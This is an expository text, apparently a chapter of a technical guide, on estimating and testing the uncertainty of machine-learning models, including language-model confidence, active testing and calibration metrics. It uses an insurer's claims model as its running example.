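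The classifier misclassified 7.89% of single images. A majority vote over the images seen so far reduced this to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image. Groß and colleagues gave the wrapper extra factors, such as the share of earlier images that agreed with the vote. For 65.9% of cases, this wrapper could guarantee an uncertainty of 0.72%, its lowest value. The mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes was 0.0356, compared with 0.0498 for a wrapper without the extra factors.

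They also tried multiplying the uncertainties of successive images, as Pai did for the airport sign detector. This method assumes independent errors, and the result was highly overconfident.

The 99.9% may be overstated, because the roughly 110,000 calibration images came from only 392 original series, and a calculation that counts them as independent would make the bounds too tight. But on the separate test series, Groß and colleagues measured no overconfidence in the wrapper's estimates. They left out the scope check because all their images were in scope, so the study is evidence only for the tree.

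Dependence did appear to cause a problem in a medical application. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) applied an uncertainty wrapper to networks that identify cell types in blood. Their calibration data contained 2.3 million cell measurements from only 33 donors. The wrapper's range for the share of each cell type usually contained the true value, but was too narrow for some samples. They suspect this was because measurements from the same donor are dependent.

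Another weakness comes from the tree's sharp boundaries. A pedestrian at 14.9 metres and one at 15.1 metres may fall in different leaves and get very different uncertainties. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother replacements and found random forests, which average many trees, the most promising. But all five were harder to interpret and slower to run. The wrapper also doesn't account for errors unrelated to its factors. If the model misreads a rare clause in a sharp scan, for example, the claim still gets the low uncertainty of its leaf.

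### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Language models need other methods because their answers can take many forms. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a softmax probability for each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "burst" has a probability of 0.9 and "pipe" has a probability of 0.5 after "burst", the answer "burst pipe" has a probability of 0.45.

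This score needs no extra computation if the vendor reveals it, but it is the probability of a particular wording, not of a meaning. The model may give one wording a probability of 0.45 and another, "a pipe burst", 0.35, so it puts at least 80% on the same cause. The method works better for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one letter. Even there, Mattei and Loureiro cite evidence that models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, but that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning before answering make their calibration worse. After a page of reasoning towards answer C, the letter C is likely to have a probability near 1 even if the reasoning was wrong.

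A user can also ask the model how sure it is. The reply may be a percentage or a word such as "might". *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* tests both forms, along with abstention, on stories in which the right degree of certainty is known. In one story, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one. A model is overconfident if it says that the pencil *is* in the blue box rather than that it might be.

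 The model that *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) examines this way is Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

Asking the model to state its confidence takes a few extra tokens and works through any interface, but the replies often hardly vary. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, put 1,000 trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B, a small model. It stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of them and got 57.2% right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance. The entropy of the probabilities for the first token of the answer had an AUROC of 0.701, also from a single run. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) finds that average stated confidence on hard ten-choice questions is 25 to 60 percentage points above the token probabilities.

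### Agreement and semantic entropy

If the vendor doesn't provide probabilities, the tester can estimate them by asking the model the same question repeatedly with random sampling switched on. The confidence score is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Ten samples require ten runs and give a score only in steps of 10%, which is coarse for an insurer interested in error rates near 2%.

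Counting identical answers works for "pay" and "refuse", but not for free text. Semantic entropy solves this by grouping the samples by meaning before measuring their spread. Suppose the insurer asks ten times what caused some water damage:

| Meaning | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A pipe burst | "burst pipe" (3), "a pipe burst" (2), "the water pipe broke" (2) | 0.7 |
| Rain came in | "rain through the roof" (1), "the roof leaked in a storm" (1) | 0.2 |
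| An appliance leaked | "leaking washing machine" (1) | 0.1 |

The semantic entropy is −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.16 bits. Treating the six wordings as six different answers would give 2.45 bits and make the model look much less certain than it is. If all ten samples had the same meaning, the entropy would be zero.

A second language model usually groups the sampled answers by judging whether two answers imply each other. Ten samples require up to 45 comparisons, and grouping mistakes change the result. The entropy also measures uncertainty about the question rather than about a particular answer. It isn't a probability of being correct, so the tester needs a calibration set to convert it into one.

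Neither agreement nor semantic entropy can detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Such mistakes may be common. When Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions, the model got all ten right on 48.2% of the questions and all ten wrong on 36.5%. If the ten wrong answers to a question are the same, agreement is perfect. Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples, but it is based on how many of the ten were correct, which an insurer can't count for a new claim without an answer key.

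### Probes

A probe predicts correctness from a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing an input. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained probes on open models with seven or eight billion parameters. For each question, they recorded one layer's activations, h, at the end of the prompt and sampled 50 answers from the model. They then fitted a linear regression, w·h + b, to predict the fraction of those answers that were correct. On new questions, the best probes explained 55% of the variation in this fraction.

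Once trained, a probe adds one multiplication to each run, and it can give its score before the model writes anything. It requires labelled questions to train on and access to the activations, which vendors of closed models rarely give. The choice of layer also matters. In Cacioli's experiment, six probes at different positions in the network had AUROCs from 0.619 to 0.837. A tester who tries all six on the final test set and reports the best will overstate how well it works, so choosing the layer requires separate data. A probe may also learn to recognise hard topics rather than errors, in which case it will do worse on topics missing from its training questions.

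### Why stated confidence departs from the internal signal

The success of probes raises the question of why a model doesn't report the information it carries about its likely errors. Miao and Ungar trained a second probe to predict the confidence a model would state, and compared the two probes' weight vectors. Their cosine similarity was below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 would mean that the vectors point the same way and 0 that they are perpendicular. So the activation patterns that predict a correct answer are almost unrelated to those that predict a confident statement.

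The way the user asks for a confidence rating also affects how well the models' directions for confidence and accuracy align. Their similarity was at most +0.26 when the models rated their confidence without solving the problem, and fell as low as −0.63 when they solved the problem and rated their confidence in the same reply. This is a reason to ask for the rating in a separate request, though even +0.26 is weak.

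*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces overconfidence partly to a small set of network components that raise a model's stated confidence whether or not its answer is right. Altering only the ten most influential components greatly improved calibration, but stronger changes also seemed to disrupt useful confidence signals. The study suggests that the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may increase overconfidence.

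Training can partly undo it, with side effects. Cacioli trained Gemma to state the share of its ten samples that had been correct. The planned experiment failed because it included only questions where the most common answer was right, which left almost no examples of low confidence. After Cacioli added the other questions, the AUROC rose from 0.554 to 0.774, but the model almost always stated either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy on the trivia questions fell by 7.5 percentage points. An insurer that retrains its model this way must test its error rate again.

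Models trained to reason at length have the same problem, and it is hard to train away. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that three such models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. One of them was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for the squared gap between stated confidence and correctness. Its calibration improved, but it got no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. From an easier to a harder mathematics benchmark, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% and its average confidence by only 9.7%.

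During training, the gradient for a given confidence value is π(u − J), where π is the probability that the model outputs this value, u is the expected reward for outputting it, and J is the average reward. If a model outputs "30%" once in a thousand answers, the gradient for "30%" is at most 0.001, however much better that value would have been. The model therefore learns to shift between the few high values it already uses.

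The proposed remedy is to first teach the model to use a wider range of confidence values. The researchers sample 50 responses to a question and set the target confidence for each response halfway between the success rate across all 50 and that response's result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). With a success rate of 60%, correct responses get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The average target is still 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, as calibration requires. They then balance the training data so that every target value is equally common. Across 16 benchmarks, this improved both calibration and ranking for all five reinforcement learning methods tested.

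Most of these experiments used models with at most about eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They show how stated confidence can go wrong, but a tester who uses a larger model has to measure how inaccurate that model's stated confidence is.

### Choosing a method

Sicking and colleagues recommend starting with the application's requirements when choosing an estimator. In their example, a factory model inspects products and passes uncertain cases to people, so that fewer than one in 10,000 products leaves with a defect. Meeting this requirement, like the insurer's, depends mainly on ranking cases by uncertainty. An application that multiplies the score by a sum of money also needs calibrated probabilities.

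DIN SPEC 92005, the German specification on uncertainty quantification, groups its requirements and recommendations under twelve headings, which give anyone choosing a method a list of matters to address. Six concern the estimate itself: sources of uncertainty, influencing factors, situation awareness, statistical confidence, calibration and overconfidence. Two concern whether people can understand the results and the method. The other four are dependencies on the surrounding system, integration into it, agnosticism, and "separation of concerns", which in Fraunhofer's papers means that a component other than the model estimates the uncertainty.

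The list fits the uncertainty wrapper unusually well. Fraunhofer IESE supplied the deputy chair of DIN's consortium, and an annex uses a wrapper for traffic signs as a worked example. Developers who prefer another method can still use the headings as a checklist, but DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expressly sets no uncertainty criteria for safety functions or health protection, such as detecting people in a hazardous area.

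For the insurer, whose model chooses between a few fixed decisions, temperature-scaled softmax is the cheapest place to start. If many errors come from poor scans, a wrapper is worth its labelling cost. The other methods suit other kinds of access, budget and task:

| Method | Access needed | Computing cost | Suitable task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature-scaled softmax | Class probabilities | Almost none | Classification |
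| Monte Carlo dropout | A network with dropout, and control over it | Tens of runs per case | Classification or detection when retraining is too expensive |
| Ensemble | Training data and code | Several trainings, and several runs per case | Small networks that may meet unfamiliar inputs |
| Uncertainty wrapper | Inputs and answers, plus measured quality factors | Almost none | Any task where measurable input conditions cause many errors |
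| Token probability | Token probabilities | None | Multiple-choice or very short answers without long reasoning |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens | Tasks where labelled cases show that the scores rank answers well |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | About ten runs per case | Short answers that a program can compare |
| Semantic entropy | Text, plus a model that compares meanings | About ten runs per case and the comparisons | Free-text answers to factual questions |
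| Probe | Activations | One training, then almost none | Large numbers of similar questions to an open model |

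## Choosing which test cases to run and label

The model can score a million claims overnight, but two senior assessors have to read every claim used in a test, so the insurer can label only a small share of its claims. Which ones it should label depends on what it wants to learn. A sample that resembles its ordinary business lets it estimate how often the model fails, but the model gets about 460 of 500 ordinary claims right, so most of those labels reveal no error. Hard claims give developers more errors to study, though testing on only the hardest ones would make the model look much worse than it is.

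### Representative samples and reweighting

The two testers in Wiesbrock's cat-and-dog example, who reported 94% and 86%, don't have to repeat their tests to arrive at the true 90.7%. They only need to weight the accuracies on cats (95%) and dogs (85%) by the real shares of the two animals, 4/7 and 3/7:

0.95 × 4/7 + 0.85 × 3/7 = 0.907.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. The first tester photographed only 100 dogs, and these now determine 43% of the result instead of 10%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in an estimate, is 1.6 percentage points. It would be 0.9 points for 1,000 animals drawn at random, so this tester's 1,000 cases give only as much precision as about 335 random ones. Wiesbrock therefore warns that testers must recalculate significance levels after reweighting.

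The method also needs test cases from every class that occurs in use, because weighting can't make up for a class with no cases. The cases within each class have to be typical of it. If all 100 dogs came from one breeder, the 85% may be wrong for other dogs. An insurer with 2,000 labelled claims from an old project, most of them about cars, could sort them by type and weight each type by its share of last year's claims. If the old project had no storm claims, the insurer would have to label some.

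### A probabilistic model of the operating domain

A real operating domain has many properties that occur together, so Wiesbrock starts from an ontology, a structured description of the things that can occur, their properties and their relations. Engineers divide each property into a few values or ranges. Each combination of these is an abstract test case, and the engineers assign it a probability. If 3/7 of the animals in the domain are dogs and a third of dogs are black, "black dog" has a probability of 1/7, so about one in seven test images should show a black dog.

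This differs from combinatorial testing, a standard technique for covering many combinations of properties with few tests. A combinatorial test set would contain roughly as many black dogs as yellowish ones, however common each is in use, so its pass rate would not estimate the system's accuracy in use.

Wiesbrock's main example is automatic train operation, where a system has to detect obstacles near the track. To generate a scene, a program first draws the type of line, such as regional, high-speed or freight. The type affects how many segments the track has and how sharply they bend. High-speed lines, for example, have no tight curves. The program gives each segment a length, a curvature and a direction, and each signal a type, a state and a position. It also adds weather, road crossings and vehicles. If it has drawn only a range for a value, such as "long" for a segment's length, it picks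 a specific value from that range at random. Recording and labelling so many situations would be expensive, so Wiesbrock recommends combining the method with simulation.

The number of combinations is the main practical obstacle. Five properties with four values each have 1,024 combinations, and few engineers could estimate a probability for every one. Wiesbrock asks them only for the overall frequency of each value (20 numbers) and for simple functions that describe dependencies, such as higher temperatures in summer. An algorithm then computes a joint distribution that fits both and represents it as a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probabilities of one property depend on the values of others. When engineers add or split a value, the algorithm recomputes the rest.

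Wiesbrock recommends dividing the classes in the description until the system is about equally likely to fail on any two cases in the same class. If the claims model does worse on handwritten claims than on typed ones, for example, "water damage" is too coarse a class. Wiesbrock concedes that hardly anyone can do this systematically with realistic resources, but argues that any approximation of the real population is better than none. Experiments on a simple example support this, as even rough models of the population did significantly better than combinatorial selection.

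That argument understates the effect of errors in the domain model. If the engineers give fog half its true frequency, a train that often fails in fog will look safer than it is, however many cases they run. A confidence bound accounts for sampling error, but not for mistakes in the distribution being sampled. The engineers can at least check each stated frequency against weather records or traffic counts, which they could not do if the assumptions were implicit in a set of test images.

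The same model can generate tests for subgroups. Wiesbrock imagines a system that is allowed to miss a person on the track in at most one case in 100 million. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average miss rate is almost exactly at the limit, but people with dark skin face 200 times the risk of people with light skin. To prevent this, testers can fix skin colour in the model, draw all other properties from their conditional distribution given that colour, and apply the limit to each group separately.

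### Ranking cases to find errors

Developers who want errors to study can run the model on a large pool of unlabelled inputs and label the most doubtful ones first. Software engineers call this test prioritisation. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, proposed a ranking that uses only the model's class probabilities:

Gini score = 1 − Σ p_k².

The score is zero if one class has all the probability and highest if all classes are equally likely. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.5, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18. An alternative is the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest probabilities, where a smaller gap means more doubt. The simplest measure is one minus the highest probability.

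With two classes, all three scores produce the same order, but with three classes they can disagree. Suppose claim A has probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, which give a Gini score of 0.51 and a margin of 0.01. Claim B has probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, which give a Gini score of 0.66 and a margin of 0.10. Claim B ranks first by Gini score because its score is higher, but claim A ranks first by margin because its margin is smaller.

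Researchers compare such rankings by the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). For n cases with m errors, it is

APFD = 1 − (sum of the errors' positions) / (n × m) + 1/(2n).

If ten claims contain two errors, and the ranking puts the errors in positions 1 and 3, the APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 85%. A random order averages 50%.

When Feng and colleagues published their score, many researchers preferred methods that examine the inside of the network. Neuron coverage favours inputs that activate many neurons or push them to unusual values, and surprise adequacy favours inputs whose activations differ most from those of the training data. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, compared 39 methods on four tasks, training 100 models for each task. Some of their APFD results on ordinary test data were:

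| Method | Digits | Clothing | Small photographs | Film reviews | Time for digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini score | 98.2% | 86.4% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 1 s |
| One minus highest probability | 98.2% | 86.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 1 s |
| Margin | 98.2% | 86.3% | 70.6% | 73.5% | 1 s |
| Distance-based surprise adequacy | 92.5% | 76.7% | 61.2% | 66.2% | 1,060 s |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 56.9% | 42.9% | 49.6% | 60.1% | 53 s |

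The simple scores clearly beat the elaborate ones, and Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference between the Gini score and the plain highest probability. (The film reviews have only two classes, so the first three rows have to agree there.)

They also corrected a flaw in the original evaluation. Feng and colleagues had tested the Gini score partly on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool the model. The alteration usually stops as soon as a wrong class becomes slightly more probable than any other, which leaves the probabilities spread out and makes the error easy to spot. The Gini score had an APFD above 98% on these inputs, but only 87.8% on digits with more realistic defects such as noise and blur.

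Later results mostly agree. *FAST* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested eight image classifiers and found average APFDs of about 83% for all three simple scores. On corrupted images, distance-based surprise adequacy did slightly better than the simple scores for three of the eight classifiers. The classifiers are all small by current standards, so these results are better evidence about the claims model than about a large language model.

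### Errors that the ranking puts last

If testers label the cases the model doubts most first, they reach its confident errors last. Suppose the model gives 80% of the insurer's claims a high confidence score and is wrong on 1% of them, and gives the other 20% a low score and is wrong on 36% of them. Its overall error rate is still the 8% given earlier. Out of 1,000 claims, labelling the 200 doubtful ones reveals 72 of the 80 errors and misses eight. If the insurer passes doubtful claims to its staff, those eight are the only errors that will reach customers.

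Chen and colleagues try to bring such errors forward. They studied features, the numbers that a hidden layer passes on to the next layer. Some features contribute almost nothing to the model's confidence when it is confidently right, but a good deal when it is confidently wrong. They conclude that these features carry noise, and remove them before calculating the ranking:

1. For each class, the developers collect training examples that the model classifies correctly with confidence above 0.9.
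2. In one of the later layers, they switch off each feature in turn and record how far the average confidence falls.
3. They mark a fixed share of the features, those with the smallest falls, as redundant for that class.
4. For a new input, they note which class the model predicts, set that class's redundant features to zero and run the remaining layers again.
5. They compute the Gini score, or another uncertainty score, from the new probabilities.

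The average APFD rose from 83.0% to 85.4% on clean images and from 71.2% to 73.6% on corrupted ones. With small labelling budgets, the method found nearly 14% more errors than the simple rankings. Processing 10,000 images took about two minutes on average, up from less than five seconds. Most of that time went into the second step, which developers need to run only once per model.

This gain is real but modest, and it takes little effort for a team with access to the network's internals. It also depends on the error coming from features that correct answers don't need. If the training labels for boat claims were wrong, the model's wrong answers about boats may depend on the same features as its right answers about cars, and removing redundant features would leave its confidence in the wrong answers unchanged. Testers therefore still have to search deliberately for confident errors.

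### Active testing

A tester can label doubtful claims more often than others and still estimate the failure rate correctly, provided that each label gets the right weight. This is called active testing. Suppose the insurer has a pool of 100,000 claims, of which 80,000 have high confidence scores and 20,000 have low ones, and can afford 500 labels. It picks m_h claims at random from each group h of size N_h. A claim in that group then has a probability of m_h/N_h of being in the sample, so each labelled claim stands for N_h/m_h claims in the pool. The estimated error rate is

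R = (1/N) Σ N_h × (share of errors among the labelled claims in group h),

where N is the size of the whole pool. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, or the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. A claim with a 1-in-352 chance of selection counts 352 times if the insurer happens to select it, so on average it counts exactly once. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any split of the labels, as long as each group gets at least one. Poor confidence scores make it less precise but can't bias it.

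The best split follows from the variance of the estimate, Σ (N_h/N)² σ_h²/m_h. Here σ_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)) is the standard deviation of the errors in a group with error rate p_h. For a fixed total, the variance is smallest when m_h is proportional to N_h σ_h, a rule known as Neyman allocation after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. For the insurer, the two products, as shares of the pool, are

- high confidence: 0.8 × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.080
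- low confidence: 0.2 × √(0.36 × 0.64) = 0.096

so about 227 labels should go to the first group and 273 to the second.

| Plan for 500 labels | High confidence | Low confidence | Average result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | about 400 | about 100 | 8% | 1.2 points |
| Groups in proportion to size | 400 | 100 | 8% | 1.0 points |
| Neyman allocation, with weights | 227 | 273 | 8% | 0.8 points |
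| Neyman allocation, without weights | 227 | 273 | 20% | – |
| Low-confidence claims only, without weights | 0 | 500 | 36% | – |

A random sample would need about 1,190 labels to match the precision of the third plan. The exact split hardly matters, since 250 labels for each group would give almost the same standard error. A rough guess at the two error rates is therefore enough to start. Forgetting the weights does far more harm, because the insurer would conclude that its model errs on 20% or even 36% of claims.

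Active testing helps less with the release requirement, which covers only the claims that the model decides alone. If these are the high-confidence claims, only 227 of the 500 labels count, and two errors among them give a 95% confidence bound of about 2.75%, above the 2% limit. For the release test, the insurer should draw all its cases at random from the claims that the model would decide. The weighted plan is more useful during development, such as for checking whether a new version has a lower overall error rate.

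### Savings on language models

Researchers don't know which questions a language model will get wrong before they test it, so they use a surrogate, usually a smaller and cheaper model, to predict its errors. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and never retrained it. They used the surrogate to estimate the expected loss on each question, and selected questions with probability proportional to that estimate. Loss here is a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. They then weighted each selected question to correct for the unequal chances of selection.

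On four text classification tasks, with up to 400 labels, this reduced the error of the estimated loss by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked even for a model with 70 billion. Active testing did badly in one case, where the 70-billion-parameter model served as its own surrogate on film reviews. The cause was wrong labels. Of the 45 reviews with the highest loss, 75% were labelled incorrectly. The weights probably made this worse. A review on which the surrogate predicts no error is unlikely to be selected and gets a large weight if it is, so a wrong label on it adds a large false error.

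Active testing also makes it harder to tell how precise the result is, because the usual formulas assume a simple random sample. Berrada and colleagues estimate the error of a single run by repeatedly resampling its weighted losses. Their nominal 95% intervals for this error contained the true value 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels. These intervals are good enough to show whether the method is working, but they don't provide the guarantee the insurer requires.

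Individual weights work less well when the model writes out its answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that the weighting method did no better than random sampling on such tasks, even when they replaced token probabilities with semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning. Wherever the surrogate was confident and the tested model was not, a few very large weights dominated the estimate. They therefore went back to groups. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the questions go into five groups by semantic entropy, one of them for questions on which all ten answers agree. The number of labels for a group is proportional to

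N_h × (√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75),

where p_h is the average share of the surrogate's answers that agree with its most common answer. This stands in for the unknown error rate. The constant 0.75 makes the rule cautious: the square root is at most 0.5, so no group can get more than 1.67 times as many labels per question as another. In the insurer's example, the ideal ratio is 4.8.

The labels needed for equal precision were:

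| Benchmark | Random sampling | Active testing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 200 | 144 | 28% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | 340 | 266 | 22% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 22 | 27% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | 80 | 68 | 15% |

The average saving was 22.9%, compared with 58% in the insurer's example, where the confidence scores separate easy claims from hard ones unusually well. A better allocation rule would not close the gap. In one experiment, the method's mean squared error was 83.7% of random sampling's, and allocating by the true variation within each group lowered it only to 82.8%. To save more, the tester needs a surrogate that predicts the model's errors better. Liu and colleagues tested the method only on questions whose answers a program can extract and compare, so the savings may not carry over to long, open-ended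 answers.

Sampling test cases by the tested model's own uncertainty, without further care, would be a mistake. When Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Generative Active Testing*, on multiple-choice questions about medicine and science, the estimation error was almost twice that of random sampling. They attribute this to confident wrong answers. Their best method reduced the error by about 40%. It uses the model's second choice to turn each question into a true-or-false statement, then scores the statement by the cross-entropy between an even split and the model's probabilities of true and false, −½(ln p + ln(1 − p)).

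This result is more convincing than the explanation Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues give for it. The score rises with the model's confidence, from 0.69 at p = 0.5 to 2.31 at p = 0.99, but they write that it gives less weight to statements on which the model is deceptively confident. If they used the score directly as a sampling weight, the method may have worked because it picked confident answers more often.

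A tester should also check any label-saving method for bias. Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators*, describe an active-testing run on newsgroup messages, where the classifier's true accuracy was 69.5%. Between 60 and 100 labels, the method overestimated the accuracy on average, and this bias grew as labels were added. Its root mean squared error still stayed between 3.4 and 3.6 points, because mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, and the variance was falling. Zhu and colleagues propose repeating the procedure many times on data with known labels and testing whether the average estimate lies within a chosen tolerance of the true accuracy. The insurer could do this with last year's claims before relying on the method for new ones.

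### Checking that a test suite can detect a worse model

The insurer will reuse its labelled claims whenever the developers change the model, so it needs to know whether those claims would reveal that a change had made the model worse. Engineers answer the same question about tests for ordinary software with mutation analysis. They plant small faults in a program and count how many of the faulty versions, called mutants, fail at least one test.

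Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapt this to neural networks in *UAMTERS*. They create some mutants by leaving dropout on while the model is in use, so that the model randomly loses 10% to 50% of the units in certain layers. Other mutants lose whole blocks of neighbouring units. They first discard the tests that the original model fails, then run the original and the mutants repeatedly on the rest. They tried this on the vision systems of three robots, which find stickers on laptops, screws in laptops and human faces.

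The traditional count of exposed mutants was of little use for the two face detectors. Every test suite exposed 100% of the mutants, because a single image with a significantly different result is enough to expose one. Lu and colleagues therefore measure how much the results change, using scores such as the share of objects found by the original model that the mutants miss. For one face detector, this share was 50% on images with one to three faces and 19% on images with ten or more, so the images with few faces were much more sensitive to the mutations. For the screw detector, the mutants missed practically nothing on 25 images in standard lighting and 0.6% of the objects on 125 images with varied exposure.

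Other scores compare the uncertainty of the original model with that of the mutant, measured, for example, by the entropy of the class probabilities. Most of these scores rose with the dropout rate, as a measure of damage should, but some did not. For the face detectors, the change in class uncertainty on falsely detected objects shrank steadily as the dropout rate increased. A tester should therefore plot any such score against the dropout rate before using it.

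The insurer could run its test claims through versions of the model with 10%, 20% and 30% dropout. If hardly any decisions change, the suite probably consists of easy claims and needs harder ones. If many decisions change, that is weaker evidence that the suite is good, because random dropout is only one kind of damage. A suite of typed claims might show many changed decisions under dropout and still miss an update that makes the model much worse at reading handwriting.

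## Measuring calibration and ranking

Once the assessors have labelled the test claims, each claim has a confidence score c between 0 and 1 and an outcome y, which is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong. The tester then has to summarise hundreds of these pairs with a few metrics. Some metrics measure calibration, some measure ranking and some mix the two, so a model can score badly on one and well on another.

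### A model that forecast its own success

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved spaces. The model was to include only conjectures it gave at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. It then spent about three weeks trying to prove or disprove them. Eight turned out to have been settled before the forecasts, and five had faulty statements. The model settled nine of the other 87, with proofs checked by computer. Its success rate was 0.103, compared with a mean forecast of 0.617.

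A reliability diagram shows where such forecasts go wrong. The tester sorts the cases into bins by score and plots each bin's success rate against its mean score. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, and overconfident ones lie below it. The five bins in this study were:

| Forecast | Problems | Mean forecast | Solved | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
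| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_k/n) |mean score in bin k − success rate in bin k|

= (42 × 0.477 + 19 × 0.568 + 17 × 0.548 + 8 × 0.450 + 1 × 0.900) / 87 ≈ 0.513.

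For applications that must avoid risk, Valdenegro-Toro suggests the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. Here it would be 0.900, but that figure comes from a single problem.

The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², so zero is perfect. Taken as probabilities, the model's forecasts scored 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% always scores. A constant forecast of 10.3% would have scored 0.093 on these problems.

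The AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Pairing each of the 9 solved problems with each of the 78 unsolved ones gives 702 pairs, and the solved problem had the higher forecast in 71.4% of them, counting ties as half. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75% (24%), but only 5 of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician could therefore use the forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many attempts would succeed.

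The evidence for overconfidence is much stronger than the evidence for ranking. Many of the problems are related, so one idea could settle two or three of them. Khaitan and colleagues therefore resampled whole groups of related problems, using a slightly larger set of 92, and got a 95% interval for the AUROC of 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the 0.5 expected from random guessing. They also don't report how much effort went into each problem. If the model worked longer on problems it rated highly, its forecasts partly caused its successes. The model also chose the problems itself and left out any it rated below 50%, so the results may not apply to problems that someone else picks and can't be used to assess its low forecasts.

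### Scores that reward honesty

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer is right with probability q but reports r. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when r = q.

The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln r if the answer is right and −ln(1 − r) if it is wrong. The expected penalty, −q ln r − (1 − q) ln(1 − r), has slope −q/r + (1 − q)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = q.

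Some plausible measures, such as the distance |r − y|, lack this property. With that measure, a forecaster who believed an answer was 70% likely to be right would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%. ECE isn't proper either. Model A had an ECE of zero even though it gave every answer 80% confidence. A developer who optimised ECE alone could end up with such a model, whereas the Brier score also rewards separating right answers from wrong ones.

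The two proper scores differ most in how they treat confident errors. A wrong answer at 99% confidence receives a penalty of 0.980 on the Brier score and 4.6 on the logarithmic score. At 99.9%, the penalties are 0.998 and 6.9. The logarithmic score is therefore better at exposing a model that is almost certain and wrong, the kind of error that would get past the insurer's staff. But a single wrong answer at 100% makes the average logarithmic score infinite, and language models often state 100%. Testers usually cap confidence, for example at 99.9%, and should report the cap because it can determine the result.

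### What recalibration can repair

A Brier score doesn't show whether the problem lies in calibration or in ranking. With c̄_k as the mean score in bin k, ȳ_k as its success rate and ȳ as the overall success rate, the score splits into three parts:

Brier = ȳ(1 − ȳ) − Σ (n_k/n)(ȳ_k − ȳ)² + Σ (n_k/n)(c̄_k − ȳ_k)².

- **Variance**, ȳ(1 − ȳ), depends only on how often the model succeeds.
- **Resolution**, which the formula subtracts, measures how much the success rate differs between bins.
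- **Unreliability**, which many authors call reliability although lower is better, is the squared calibration gap.

For the 87 conjectures, the parts add up to 0.093 − 0.010 + 0.267 = 0.350. The remaining 0.001 comes from differences between forecasts in the same bin.

Recalibration can remove the unreliability. Replacing each forecast with the success rate of its bin would have given a Brier score of about 0.083. That is only 0.010 better than forecasting 10.3% for every problem, and some of this gain is due to chance. Sorting 87 problems into these bins at random would produce a gain (resolution) of about 0.004 on average.

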